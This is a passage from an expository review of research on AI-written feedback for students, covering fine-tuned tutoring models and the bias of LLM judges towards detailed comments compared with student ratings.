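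Pădurean, Liut and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback*, used comments by students instead. In a beginners' course at the University of Auckland, students played the role of tutor and wrote about 1,900 comments on 30 faulty C programs. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on these and compared them with the same models under a plain prompt and under an engineered one, which asked for a short, friendly, Socratic hint. Two experts judged whether the comments were correct:

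| Model | Plain prompt | Engineered prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56.7% (256 words) | 71.7% (28 words) | 86.7% (48 words) |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 55.0% (211 words) | 80.0% (26 words) | 88.3% (68 words) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81.7% (411 words) | 96.7% (36 words) | – |

The fine-tuned models were correct more often than the students whose comments they learned from. In a sample of 300 student comments, 77% were correct. But the researchers tested the models on the same 30 programs the students had commented on, and apparently set none of them aside during training. If so, the models had seen about 63 student comments on each test program, and might do worse on a new assignment.

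Pădurean and colleagues measured style by length and by whether a comment gave a fix or mentioned variables and line numbers, but they did not measure certainty. Their examples suggest that feedback in a Socratic style can still be wrong. One program added up the positions of numbers in a list instead of the numbers themselves. Under the engineered prompt, Llama was friendlier and asked the right question about this, but it then told the student to look closely at a condition that was already correct, which could mislead them. The fine-tuned version stated flatly where the problem was, and it was right.

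### Judges that prefer detail

Much of this research uses language models to rate the results, and sometimes to provide the training signal, but models rate feedback differently from students. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compares how 321 high school students in Japan and six models rated 222 AI-written comments on biology answers. Both groups used the same six criteria, such as clarity and trustworthiness. In 372 of the 387 cases where a model's rating differed from the students' average by at least one point on the three-point scale, the model's rating was higher.

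The models particularly overrated comprehensive comments. The researchers examined 92 cases in which at least two models had scored a comment much higher than the students did. In 34 of them, the prompt for the comment had asked for all the information needed to reach the answer. An even split across the six equally common types of comment would have given about 15. The models also favored arrows and other symbols, and some justified their ratings by citing a textbook or a teacher's explanation that they had never seen.

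The students' ratings don't measure learning, and a student may dislike a detailed comment that would have helped. Still, training against such a judge is likely to produce longer comments with more claims, each of which can be wrong. Unless the wording also became more tentative, the feedback would become more over-authoritative as its scores improved.

Using a small model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Qwen3-VL 8B had the fewest large disagreements with the students (21) because it gave middling scores to most comments. But its scores barely correlated with which types of comment the students preferred (a rank correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5). Preference training needs a judge that can tell which of two comments is better, so a school that used this model to train another on its own machines would probably get little useful guidance.

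Developers could avoid the bias towards detail by training on pairs that differ only in certainty, such as the survey comment with and without "probably". They would prefer the version closer to a calibrated confidence estimate, so no judge would have to compare the two. If they instead preferred the unhedged version whenever the judgment turned out to be right, it would win seven pairs in ten for judgments that are right 70% of the time, and the model would wrongly learn to drop the hedge.
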